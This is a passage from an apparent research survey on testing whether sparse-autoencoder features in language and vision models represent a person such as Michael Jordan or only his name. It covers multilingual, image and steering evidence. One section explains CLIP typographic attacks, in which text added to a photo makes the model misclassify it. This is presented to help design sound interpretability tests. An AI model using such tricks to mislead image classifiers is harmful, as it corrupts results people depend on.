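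Features shared by 9 to 15 of the languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This doesn't quite match Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose first layers were highly language-specific, but Andrylie and colleagues counted only very frequent features. No feature for a person would fire on a tenth of the tokens in any language, so their search could not have found a feature for "Jordan in Japanese" even if the model had one.

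In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) present what looks like strong evidence against Karne's results. They identified the neurons and SAE features associated with a language such as Hindi, then converted the Hindi texts into Latin letters and identified them again. Overlap between the two sets was low, typically below 0.3. Overlap with the English set was close to zero, so the model did not process the romanised text as English either. Shuffling the words of each sentence, by contrast, had only a limited effect on most sets. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, but the separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

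The two results are compatible. Verma and colleagues looked only at units that respond mainly to one language, and these unsurprisingly depend on its script. Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, including those for its content. The texts also differ. Serbs themselves write Serbian in Latin letters, whereas software produced the romanised Hindi, and a model will have been trained on little text spelled that way.

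Language features matter to a Jordan test mainly as a source of false positives. If the researcher searches for features active on ジョーダン in Japanese texts, many of the strongest will be features for Japanese or for foreign names written in katakana, the script Japanese uses for them. The researcher can identify both kinds by checking whether they are also active in Japanese texts about LeBron James and about people with no connection to sport.

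### Is English the internal default?

The English-word reading would be most plausible if models translated everything into English before working with it. There is some evidence that they do. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work with the logit lens, which found that middle layers predict English words before words in the output language.

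Their experiments suggest that a shared space does not depend on English. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and trained transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers. They gave each feature a multilingual score, which is the entropy of its activity across the five languages divided by $\log 5$, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Sakata and colleagues also used entropy, for ambiguous names. A feature that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1, one that fires in a single language scores 0, and one that divides its activity equally between two languages scores $\log 2/\log 5 = 0.43$. In the 12-layer models the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end, whatever the share of English. The score rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers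 5 and 6, in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English, so that model's shared features cannot be English words.

English still had some influence when it was in the training text. The overlap between the other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. However, the models had fewer than 200 million parameters, and the four-layer ones didn't show the rise and fall.

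*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses models that were each trained on only one language. After a rotation aligned the activations of an English model and a German model, inserting the English model's activation into the German model changed the German model's factual prediction in 85% of cases. A German model can evidently develop representations similar to an English model's without training on English text, perhaps because texts in both languages describe the same world.

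The strongest recent case for English is that of Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for passages that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In the model's 34 layers they saw three stages:

1. At layers 15 and 16, an activation from a run that was translating into English switched most of the outputs to English. It made no difference whether the activation came from the same passage, from another passage or from an average over all of them.
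2. At layer 17, an activation from the same passage began to work better than one from another passage, so it now carried some of the content.
3. Around layer 24, the model distinguished between closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk.

Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B went through the stages in the same order, though the boundaries were less sharp in Llama. But the model had been asked for English in the runs that supplied the English signal, so the activation may have carried that request as well as any default to English. The signal also worked equally well when it came from an unrelated passage, so it is evidence about how the model chooses its output language. It does not show that the content arrives as English words.

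Copying whole activations switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English, while adding or removing the relevant SAE features left the figure at 0% to 5%. A researcher who inspected only the features would have missed the signal.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku use multilingual features, but that English is the model's default output language. For example, the shared features for largeness often promoted the English words "large" and "big" more directly than their French or Chinese equivalents.

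On this evidence, English has an advantage mostly where models produce words, and the idea that they do all their processing in English looks too strong. A feature labelled "Michael Jordan" could still be an English-word feature, and testing whether it fires on 约旦 would give much better evidence than any general result about multilingual models.

### Evidence from names

Language models may match names across languages less well than ordinary words. A model can infer much about a foreign word for "large" from its context, but it must have learned that 乔丹 is the man English texts call Jordan. There is little evidence about single features for names, although the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the bridge in several languages. Most studies of names test the model's answers or its whole activations.

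Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 open models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They also had the models translate the two names in each fact, such as France and Paris, between every pair of languages. When a model failed all four translations (each name in both directions), it gave the correct answer in both languages less than 10% of the time. However, Llama 3.1 8B got at least one of the four translations right in 99% of cases but answered correctly in both languages in only 60%.

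So linking the names seems necessary, or nearly so, for consistent answers, but not sufficient. The failures make up only about 2,000 of Llama's 356,000 cases. They are probably unusual, and may simply involve things the model learned little about in one of the languages.

Liu and colleagues improved the answers by adding the English name in brackets after the foreign one. This raised accuracy from 43% to 56% for OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mostly on English text, and from 73% to 76% for Gemma 3 12B. In a feature test, adding the English name would invalidate the experiment, because it puts the string "Jordan" back into the text.

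The study of aliases by Gopal and colleagues isolates script more directly, by keeping the question and the two people fixed and changing only the script of the names. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. With questions in Malayalam, it recognised 5.3% of a subset of 374 pairs written in Malayalam script. As with Latin letters, the model had more information than its answers showed, since it still preferred "yes" more strongly for a matching pair than for a non-matching one 92.5% of the time.

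Gopal and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell whether two names match, using only activations from names in Latin letters. When they applied it to names in Devanagari, its balanced accuracy was 92.5%. A simple comparison of spellings did equally well, so they rebuilt the non-matching pairs with names that were more alike. The classifier then scored 90.8% and the spelling comparison 79.6%. This suggests that some information about which names match carries over between the scripts and isn't captured by the spelling measures they tested. Because the classifier compares pairs of names using whole activations, the result doesn't show that any single feature responds to the person.

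Their experiments on spelling suggest that familiarity with a name's written form matters more than its length. Devanagari names took about three times as many tokens as Latin ones. Five automatic romanisation schemes shortened the Devanagari names from an average of 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 without reliably improving the answers. The schemes produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names. When the researchers substituted the usual spelling, accuracy returned to the level for Latin names. A test should therefore use the form that readers of the language know, because a homemade transliteration of "Jordan" would mostly test how the model handles odd spellings.

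### When the feature fires in English only

Suppose a Jordan feature fires on 90% of English mentions of the player but 20% of Chinese ones. We would expect a drop if the feature responds to the string, but there are several other possible explanations. For example, the model may not recognise the player under his Chinese name, which we can check by asking it in Chinese where he was born.

The model may also combine the tokens of a name at a later layer in Chinese than in English. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models split many Arabic words into small fragments and reassembled them in the first layers, up to layer 3. If a similar delay explains why a feature responds only to the English form, a feature from a later layer may respond to both.

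The SAE may be the problem. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English mainly learn what is frequent in English, and represent connections between languages weakly or not at all. The paper is about features for steering the output language, but a connection between "Jordan" and 乔丹 could be weak or missing for the same reason. The obvious remedy is an SAE trained on several languages. If none is available, a linear classifier trained on English activations and tested on Chinese ones can again check whether the SAE has missed something. The Chinese texts should include some about the country, the statistician and other players, because the classifier, like the feature, could have learned the English word or basketball rather than the person.

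## The same bearer in photographs, drawings and text

A translated name is still a name, but a photograph of Michael Jordan contains no name unless one is printed somewhere in the picture, such as on his shirt. If a feature fires on both the word "Jordan" and his photograph, the spelling and sound of his name can't directly explain why. Testing for this requires a model that accepts pictures. Neuroscience researchers first used the test on neurons in the human brain.

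### The Halle Berry neuron

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, worked with eight epilepsy patients. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, a region involved in memory, to find where their seizures began. Earlier recordings had already turned up a unit that responded only to pictures of the basketball player Michael Jordan. (A unit is one neuron, or a few whose signals the recording cannot separate.)

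The patients first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture excited a unit, the researchers collected three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing and showed them in a later session, mixed with pictures of other people and things. They therefore tested each unit on more than the picture that had first excited it.

One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show her. This is a good control because it varies the person and the costume separately.

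The researchers scored each unit by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area is the probability that a random picture of the person produces a stronger response than a random picture of something else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The Halle Berry neuron scored 0.99. The measure needs no firing threshold and works equally well for a feature.

Two of the other units are useful for designing tests of features. One fired for pictures of the Sydney Opera House and for pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Its response matched what the patient thought the building was. A model can also misidentify a picture, so the researcher has to ask it who is in each one. The other unit fired for all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston alone, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A perfect referent feature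 would fire for both, so some of the pictures of Jordan should include other people.

Few units responded to both a person and the person's written name. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and eight of those responded to a person and to that person's name but no other name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found a larger share, with 86 of 314 units responding to both a picture and the matching written name. The shares are not directly comparable, partly because Niediek and colleagues had first removed units that responded to more than one picture.

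Even the Halle Berry neuron could in principle respond to her name rather than to her. If her face brings the name to the patient's mind, a neuron for the name would also fire to the photographs, the drawing and the Catwoman pictures. A picture of another woman called Halle Berry would distinguish the two possibilities, but no other Halle Berry is famous. Jordan is a better subject because more than one famous person has that name.

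### One cell per person, or a sparse code?

A grandmother cell is a neuron that responds to one person and nothing else. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain uses such cells widely. Its evidence includes a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. But that neuron also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues favoured a sparse code, in which each cell responds to a small fraction of the things a person knows, over the grandmother-cell interpretation. Some of their units responded to two people. Half an hour of recording also covers only a tiny part of what a patient can recognise, so if each cell responded to only one person, the researchers would have been very lucky to find that person among so few pictures.

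*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimated that fraction from 34 recording sessions, with an average of 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The estimate assumes that the cells represent what a picture shows, but they might instead signal how familiar it is.

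Such a cell can easily look like a grandmother cell. If it has a 0.54% chance of responding to each of 88 unrelated pictures, the chance that it responds to none of them is $0.9946^{88} \approx 0.62$. A lack of response to random controls is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or a feature is selective. A researcher can show a model many thousands of pictures, and can also pick the ones most likely to expose a second response.

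Research on human neurons suggests where to look. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) found in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* that when a neuron responds to more than one person or place, these are typically related. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

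A shared topic doesn't always explain which people a neuron responds to. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a neuron that fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who play opponents of the boxer Rocky, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who plays Rocky. A neuron for the *Rocky* films should have fired to all three. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the response to an association the patient had learned, while other researchers have proposed that some of these neurons respond to faces that look alike.

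The control pictures for Jordan should include his teammate Scottie Pippen, his coach Phil Jackson and Bugs Bunny, his co-star in *Space Jam*. They should also include people who merely look like him.

### The CLIP neurons of 2021

The best-known artificial counterparts come from CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, using a separate network for each. In 2021 its developer, OpenAI, reported neurons in the picture network that respond to an idea in several visual forms. One responds to Spider-Man in costume or drawn, to a photograph of a spider, and to a picture of the word "spider". OpenAI compared it to the Halle Berry neuron. The full study, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), builds its account around this parallel with the brain.

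These neurons respond to much more than a particular picture or spelling, but the examples suggest that they respond to things associated with the bearer, not only to the bearer. A neuron that tracked only Spider-Man would not respond to a spider. The evidence for the Halle Berry neuron is stronger because it did not respond to other Catwomen. Similarly, a feature for *Friends* and a feature for Jennifer Aniston would both fire on a still of her from the series, so a researcher would need pictures of Aniston in other roles and of her co-stars without her to tell the two features apart.

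The strength of the response also matters, because Goh and colleagues found that what a neuron responds to sometimes changes abruptly between medium and strong activations. For example, a neuron could respond strongly to one person and moderately to everything associated with that person.

CLIP can also recognise things for which it has no obvious neuron. It often identified photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron.

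### Why a picture with the name in it tests reading

CLIP learned to read, and this made it easy to fool. One of its neurons fires on piggy banks and also on the string "$$$". By adding such strings to a photograph of a dog, OpenAI made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. OpenAI named these typographic attacks, and they work as follows:

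1. The lettering activates a neuron that the object would also activate.
2. Later calculations receive only the neuron's value, which is the same whether it came from the lettering or from the object.
3. If the value is high enough, the classification follows the lettering.

A written name can also spoil a test of a Jordan feature. Many pictures of him in a Chicago Bulls shirt show "JORDAN" across the back. A feature that responds to the written name could fire on these pictures even if it doesn't respond to his face, and a researcher might mistake this for recognition of the man. Magazine covers, autographs, captions and watermarks create the same problem, and so does a question such as "Is this Michael Jordan?" next to the picture.

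Editing the picture solves this. Ignoring the feature's values at the lettering isn't enough, because the vision network usually mixes information from the whole picture before the language model receives it, so the values at Jordan's face may already depend on the name on his shirt.

Better still, the researcher can edit each picture in two ways, by blurring the name and by covering the face. The rates here are invented:

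| | Name legible | Name blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Face visible | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Face covered | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The lettering raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.85 when the face is covered, and the face raises it from 0.10 to 0.70 when the name is blurred. So this feature responds to both, which we could not have learned from the unedited pictures. A further version could replace "JORDAN" with "PIPPEN" and keep the face unchanged, to see whether the false name suppresses the feature.

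### Choosing the pictures

Lettering is only one of the things that a picture of Jordan shares with other pictures. The rival readings predict the following:

| Picture | Legible "Jordan" | Name "Jordan", read or recalled | Facial appearance | Basketball | Bearer: the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan in a game, name legible | fires | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Jordan in a suit, no lettering | no | fires | fires | no | fires |
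| The actor Michael B. Jordan in a suit | no | fires | no | no | no |
| A look-alike in a suit | no | no | fires | no | no |
| Scottie Pippen in a "JORDAN" shirt | fires | fires | no | fires | no |
| LeBron James in a game, lettering blurred | no | no | no | fires | no |

The picture of the actor helps distinguish a feature for the name from a feature for the player. A model that recognises the player in a photograph may also retrieve his name, so a feature for the name could fire even if the photograph contains no lettering. That feature should also fire on the actor, provided that the model recognises him. Without this control, a name-token feature could pass a picture test for the same reason that a neuron for the name "Halle Berry" could.

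Showing the same shirt on another person tests for a response to the clothing, as the Catwoman control does. It is also worth using pictures of Jordan in other clothes, such as those from his baseball and golf games or his many interviews in a suit. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* notes that the pictures in the human experiments varied in background, pose and clothing for this reason.

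Drawings lack the skin texture, lighting and colours of a photograph. A feature that fires on photographs of Jordan but not on drawings may depend on those details, or the model may not recognise the drawings. Many caricatures of athletes include a ball or a caption, which the researcher has to remove. The Jumpman logo, a silhouette of Jordan leaping with a ball, is a poor choice of drawing because it is also a shoe brand's trademark, and a feature for sportswear could fire on it.

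As with descriptions, the researcher should check in a separate run who the model identifies in each picture. If the model mistakes the look-alike for Jordan, even a perfect referent feature will fire. Some chat models decline to name people from their faces, so a question about the man's birthplace or a choice between several names may work better than "Who is this?"

### Reading a feature from a picture

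A picture has no name tokens, so the feature can't be read at the last token of the name. Vision-language models usually cut a picture into patches and turn these into a series of vectors, which the language model processes much like tokens. In the experiments described below, LLaVA-NeXT, an open model of this kind, uses a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches.

Averaging over all 576 patches of a picture can hide a strong response. If Jordan's face covers 20 patches and the feature has a value of 10 on each and zero elsewhere, the average is $200/576 \approx 0.35$. Taking the highest value avoids this, but with 576 patches a feature has even more chances to activate when it shouldn't than it does in a long description. One compromise is to average over only the patches that cover the person, and over a region of the same size in every control picture.

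It also helps to check where in a picture the feature fires, because a feature that seems to fire on Jordan may be firing on the crowd behind him. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, show an SAE feature associated with a park bench that also fires on the surrounding grass. They scored how closely the inputs that activate a feature resemble one another. At layer 15 of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average was 0.869 for text and 0.492 for pictures.

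The best layer for testing pictures may be later than the best layer for testing text. In the models that *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) examines, representations of pictures come to resemble those of text only in the later layers, leaving few layers to use them. Copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the gap between the models' performance on pictures and text. If a Jordan feature at a middle layer responds only to his name, the researcher should try a later layer before concluding that the model represents his picture and name separately.

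### How many features respond to both?

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tried to count the features that represent the same thing in pictures and in text. They used an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT, and examined the first 5,000. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on pictures with accompanying questions and answers. For each feature, find the five examples with the highest average activation over the picture and the five with the highest average over the text.
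2. Have a larger model describe what the five pictures have in common, and separately what the five texts have in common.
3. Convert both descriptions into vectors with two other models, CLIP and ALIGN, and measure their similarity.
4. Label the feature multimodal if both similarities exceed 0.8. Otherwise, label it visual or textual, depending on which description fits its own examples better.

They labelled 2,291 features textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal. The remaining 2,107 or so had no usable description. The multimodal features make up under 5% of those with a label, but this number depends heavily on the threshold:

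| Similarity required | Multimodal features | Share of the 249 features with both descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 9% |

There is no natural threshold for counting a feature as multimodal, so the count is weak evidence of how many features are shared. The count also depends on the pictures used. Among the first 1,000 features, the researchers found 19 multimodal ones with their main dataset and nine with another based on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

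The similarity is also measured between two descriptions, so it doesn't directly test whether the feature responds to one person in both forms. Suppose a feature fires on Jordan in pictures and in text. If the larger model describes the pictures as "a man in a red shirt" and the texts as "Michael Jordan", the feature will probably fall below the threshold. A general basketball feature could pass easily, because both of its descriptions would mention basketball. The multimodal examples that Lanza and colleagues print are about topics, kayaking and breakfast food, rather than individual people.

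Some agreement may come from the procedure. The larger model was given the questions and answers when it described the pictures, and the pictures when it described the texts, although its instructions were to rely mainly on whichever it was describing. Each text also came with its picture. A feature's value at a word can depend on a picture that came before it, so the value at "kayak" may partly reflect the photograph. A test of a Jordan feature should run the pictures and the sentences through the model separately.

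In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) also saw features in an earlier LLaVA model that were active on both a picture and text about the same concept. They describe this evidence, which comes from individual examples, as preliminary.

### Why an SAE gives one concept two features

A feature can fail to respond to any picture of Jordan even though the model connects his picture with his name. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in CLIP and three similar models. These models turn each picture and each caption into a single vector. A concept can have different directions in the picture vectors and the caption vectors, although one would expect the same direction in both because training places a picture near its caption.

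To test this, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on pictures and another on captions. They looked for features that tended to be active together on a picture and its caption, and compared the features' directions. In all four models the directions usually differed, even for features whose activations were highly correlated. For example, the two features for baseball in CLIP had a cosine distance of 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. The two features for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees.

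This gives an SAE trained on both pictures and captions a reason to split the concept. Let $\boldsymbol\phi$ be its direction in pictures and $\boldsymbol\psi$ its direction in text, both of length 1, and let $\rho = \boldsymbol\phi \cdot \boldsymbol\psi$. The SAE has two options:

- **Two features.** One has the direction $\boldsymbol\phi$ and fires on pictures, and the other has the direction $\boldsymbol\psi$ and fires on text. Each reconstructs its own input exactly, so the error is zero.
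- **One shared feature.** The best direction is halfway between the two, $(\boldsymbol\phi+\boldsymbol\psi)/\|\boldsymbol\phi+\boldsymbol\psi\|$. Its cosine with each of them is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, so the squared error on either input is

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For policemen, $\rho = 1 - 0.50 = 0.50$ and the error of the shared feature is 0.25. For baseball, the error is 0.21. The SAE can avoid this error by using two features. Only one of them has to be active on any input, so the sparsity requirement does little to prevent the split.

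The split uses an extra place in the dictionary. When there are too few places, the SAE has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge the closest ones, which need not belong to the same concept. If the direction for pictures of Jordan is closer to the one for pictures of Pippen than to the one for Jordan's name, the SAE may give the two men a shared picture feature and keep a separate feature for Jordan's name.

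Some researchers add a term to the training loss that rewards shared features. Lee and colleagues analysed two such terms in a simplified case with one concept. One has no effect until its weight reaches $2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is about 0.67 for policemen. Above that weight, the SAE switches to the shared feature, with the full error of 0.25.

These results come from models that produce one vector per picture or caption. The calculation applies wherever a concept has two directions, but the difference between those directions may be larger or smaller in chatbots that process pictures patch by patch.

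### Separate SAEs, aligned afterwards

Lee and colleagues' own solution is to leave the two SAEs separate and match their features after training. They compute the correlation between every picture feature and every text feature over a large set of captioned pictures, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The pairing only renumbers the text features, so it doesn't change their directions or worsen the reconstructions.

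They tested this with CLIP by using only the feature values to find the right caption for a picture. With separate SAEs whose features had been matched, the correct caption ranked first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for one SAE trained on both kinds of input and 7.1% for the better of the two methods that add a term to the loss. Before matching, the separate SAEs scored 0.0%, since feature 500 in one was unrelated to feature 500 in the other. On classifying pictures without further training, however, one of the methods with an added loss term scored slightly higher than matching, 26.6% against 25.1%.

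For a test of a Jordan feature, this means that failure on pictures is weak evidence against a referent feature. The researcher should look for a partner that fires on pictures of him and test the two as a pair. The pair still needs the same controls, because a high correlation can come from association. Take these invented correlations:

| | Text feature "Jordan" | Text feature "Bulls" |
|---|---|---|
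| Pictures of Jordan | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Pictures of the Bulls | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The "Jordan" feature is clearly the best partner for the pictures of Jordan. But that pairing leaves the other two features with a correlation of 0.2, for a total of 0.8, while the opposite pairing totals 1.0. The method would therefore match the pictures of Jordan with "Bulls", so it makes sense to inspect a feature's highest correlations as well as its assigned partner.

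Even a correct match between a picture feature and a text feature does not show that the text feature is a referent feature. Captions of Jordan's pictures mostly call him Jordan, so a picture feature for the man could correlate highly with a text feature for the string "Jordan", and that text feature would still fire on the statistician.

### Drawings made of text

Researchers can run a version of the picture test on models without using photographs. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, a set of informal research notes from Anthropic, gave Claude models two kinds of drawings made of text. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture. SVG, a vector drawing format, describes a picture in code, with one line for a circle and another for a curve. The researchers removed all comments and labels that might identify what the drawings showed.

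In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature that fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages also fired on the eyes of an ASCII face and an SVG face. The symbol "@" alone did not activate it. The feature fired only when earlier lines had established that the drawing was a face, and it stopped firing when the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the head. Similarly, in a human artist's drawing of a dog, no nose feature fired until the researchers moved the nose below the eyes in the code.

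The features also misfired in ways that look like associations. When the researchers moved the lines for the mouth away from those for the eyes in another drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths fired most strongly on the dog's red collar.

Tarng and colleagues describe features for body parts, animals and objects such as bicycle wheels, but none for a named person. Extending the test to Jordan would be difficult, because a simple drawing may not contain enough detail for the model to recognise him. Their distinction between two types of feature is still relevant. Some features respond to a smile in the drawing, while others, such as one they label "say smile", fire just before the model is likely to produce the word. A feature that fires on a photograph of Jordan could likewise be helping the model produce his name. Comparing its values on the picture with its values just before the answer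 would help to show which type it is.

### Features for named people

The closest published evidence on people comes from *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a version of CLIP in which few features are active at a time, so it needs no separate SAE. Pictures and captions share its 55,296 features from the start. Most of these features responded to both pictures and text, whereas earlier researchers had found that most features of SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP responded to only one or the other.

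For each feature, Qin and colleagues listed the words and pictures that activated it most, out of 98,619 words and 80,000 pictures. One feature had David Beckham at the top of both lists, and others had Lionel Messi and Ryan Gosling. So a feature can respond to both a person's name and pictures of that person, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does for a landmark. But lists of top examples have the same weakness for pictures as for text, which is that the examples may contain the name. The top pictures for the "dog" and "cat" features, for instance, included images of printed words.

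Qin and colleagues also followed the features through training. The Beckham feature first responded to goatees, then to Gosling, and only later to Beckham. The Messi feature began with a mixture of sports pictures and narrowed to football, then to Messi. The Beckham feature may still respond to facial appearance and the Messi feature to football, although a feature's history doesn't determine what it responds to at the end. Pictures of other bearded men, of Beckham clean-shaven, and of Messi's teammates in the same shirt would test this.

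## Changing the feature and watching the output

The tests so far show when a feature fires, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, a researcher changes the feature's value while the model runs and compares the output with the usual one.

Setting SAE feature $i$ to a chosen value $v$ means changing the residual stream from $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(v - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

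Ablation sets $v$ to zero or below. In the toy example of a sparse autoencoder, $\mathbf{x}$ was $(3, 1)$, and feature 1 had the value 2 and the direction $(1, 0)$. Setting this value to zero changes $\mathbf{x}$ to $(1, 1)$. Clamping it to 10 gives $(11, 1)$, which is more than three times as long as the original. Later layers may never have received anything like it during training, so their response may be poor evidence of what the feature normally does.

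### What each reading predicts

Turning a feature up, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, shows which outputs it can cause. A name-token feature for "Jordan" should make the model print that name more often, while a referent feature for Michael Jordan should change the model's answers about people. For example, if a researcher asks where an unknown person named Daniel Price was born and turns up the referent feature on the tokens of his name, the model should become more likely to answer "New York", Jordan's birthplace.

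Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento". If the California features had only promoted the word "California", the model would have printed that word. But they could still represent the word rather than the state, if later layers use the word to look up the capital. This experiment can't separate the two possibilities because California has no well-known namesake with a different capital. Prompts about Jordan can separate them because the statistician shares his name.

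Ablation shows which outputs depend on the feature. The three readings predict these effects on the model's answers:

| Question | Name-token feature, "Jordan" | Referent feature, the player | Topic feature, basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city was the basketball player Michael Jordan born? | worse | worse | perhaps worse |
| In which city was the basketball star who spent 1994 playing baseball for the Birmingham Barons born? | no change | worse | perhaps worse |
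| At which university does the statistician Michael Jordan teach? | worse | no change | no change |
| How many players does a basketball team have on court? | no change | no change | worse |

The first column assumes a feature that responds to "Jordan" when the model reads it. Some features instead promote a word the model is about to write. Ablating a feature that promotes "Jordan" would not change any of the four answers, because none of them contains that word, but it would make the model less likely to complete "The Chicago Bulls drafted Michael" with "Jordan".

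### Jordan and Batkin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known interventions involving Jordan concern how a model decides whether to answer at all. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan. For Batkin it apologised and reported finding no definitive record of him. When they removed the chat format and gave the model only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Their attribution graphs suggest the following process in a chat:

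1. Features that fire on chat prompts in general activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. The tokens of a name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, a group of features related to him activates features for known entities and known answers.
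4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model names the sport.

The researchers then changed some of the features in each prompt:

| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Turn up the known-entity and known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan | Suppress the known-answer features | The model sometimes gives an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
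| Jordan | Turn up the unknown-name features | The model still doesn't decline |

The last result was unexpected. Perhaps the known-entity features were still active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. The successful interventions also needed quite high strengths compared with the features' values on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

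The known-entity features are not specific to Jordan. Several of them were weakly active when the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. So they seem to signal that a name is familiar, even when the model lacks the fact requested. The random sports also suggest this, since a feature that carried information about Jordan should have favoured basketball.

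The interventions described here changed the general features, not the ones related to Jordan himself, so they don't show what the Jordan features do. Batkin's name differs from Jordan's only in the surname, and a feature for the string "Michael Jordan" could activate the known-entity features just as well as a feature for the player. To test whether the Jordan features respond to the name or the player, a researcher could suppress them while asking about the statistician Michael Jordan, or turn them up on the Batkin prompt and see whether the model answers basketball.

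### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found features for familiar and unfamiliar names. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they looked for SAE features that fired at the last token of one group of names but not the other, whatever the type of entity. One feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

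Adding the direction of the unknown-entity feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, scaled to about twice the norm of the residual stream, made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the known-entity feature had a smaller effect on refusals, but it could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Ten random SAE features, added at the same strength, served as a comparison. The unknown-entity feature seems to work partly by reducing how much later attention heads attend to the name.

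These experiments show that the features can affect the output, but the strengths are again very high. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering and saw the share of questions the model declined rise from 33% to 79%. They then took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the same feature to two chosen values, changing it only at the last token of the name:

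| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, high but within the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the original steering reaches | 49.0% |

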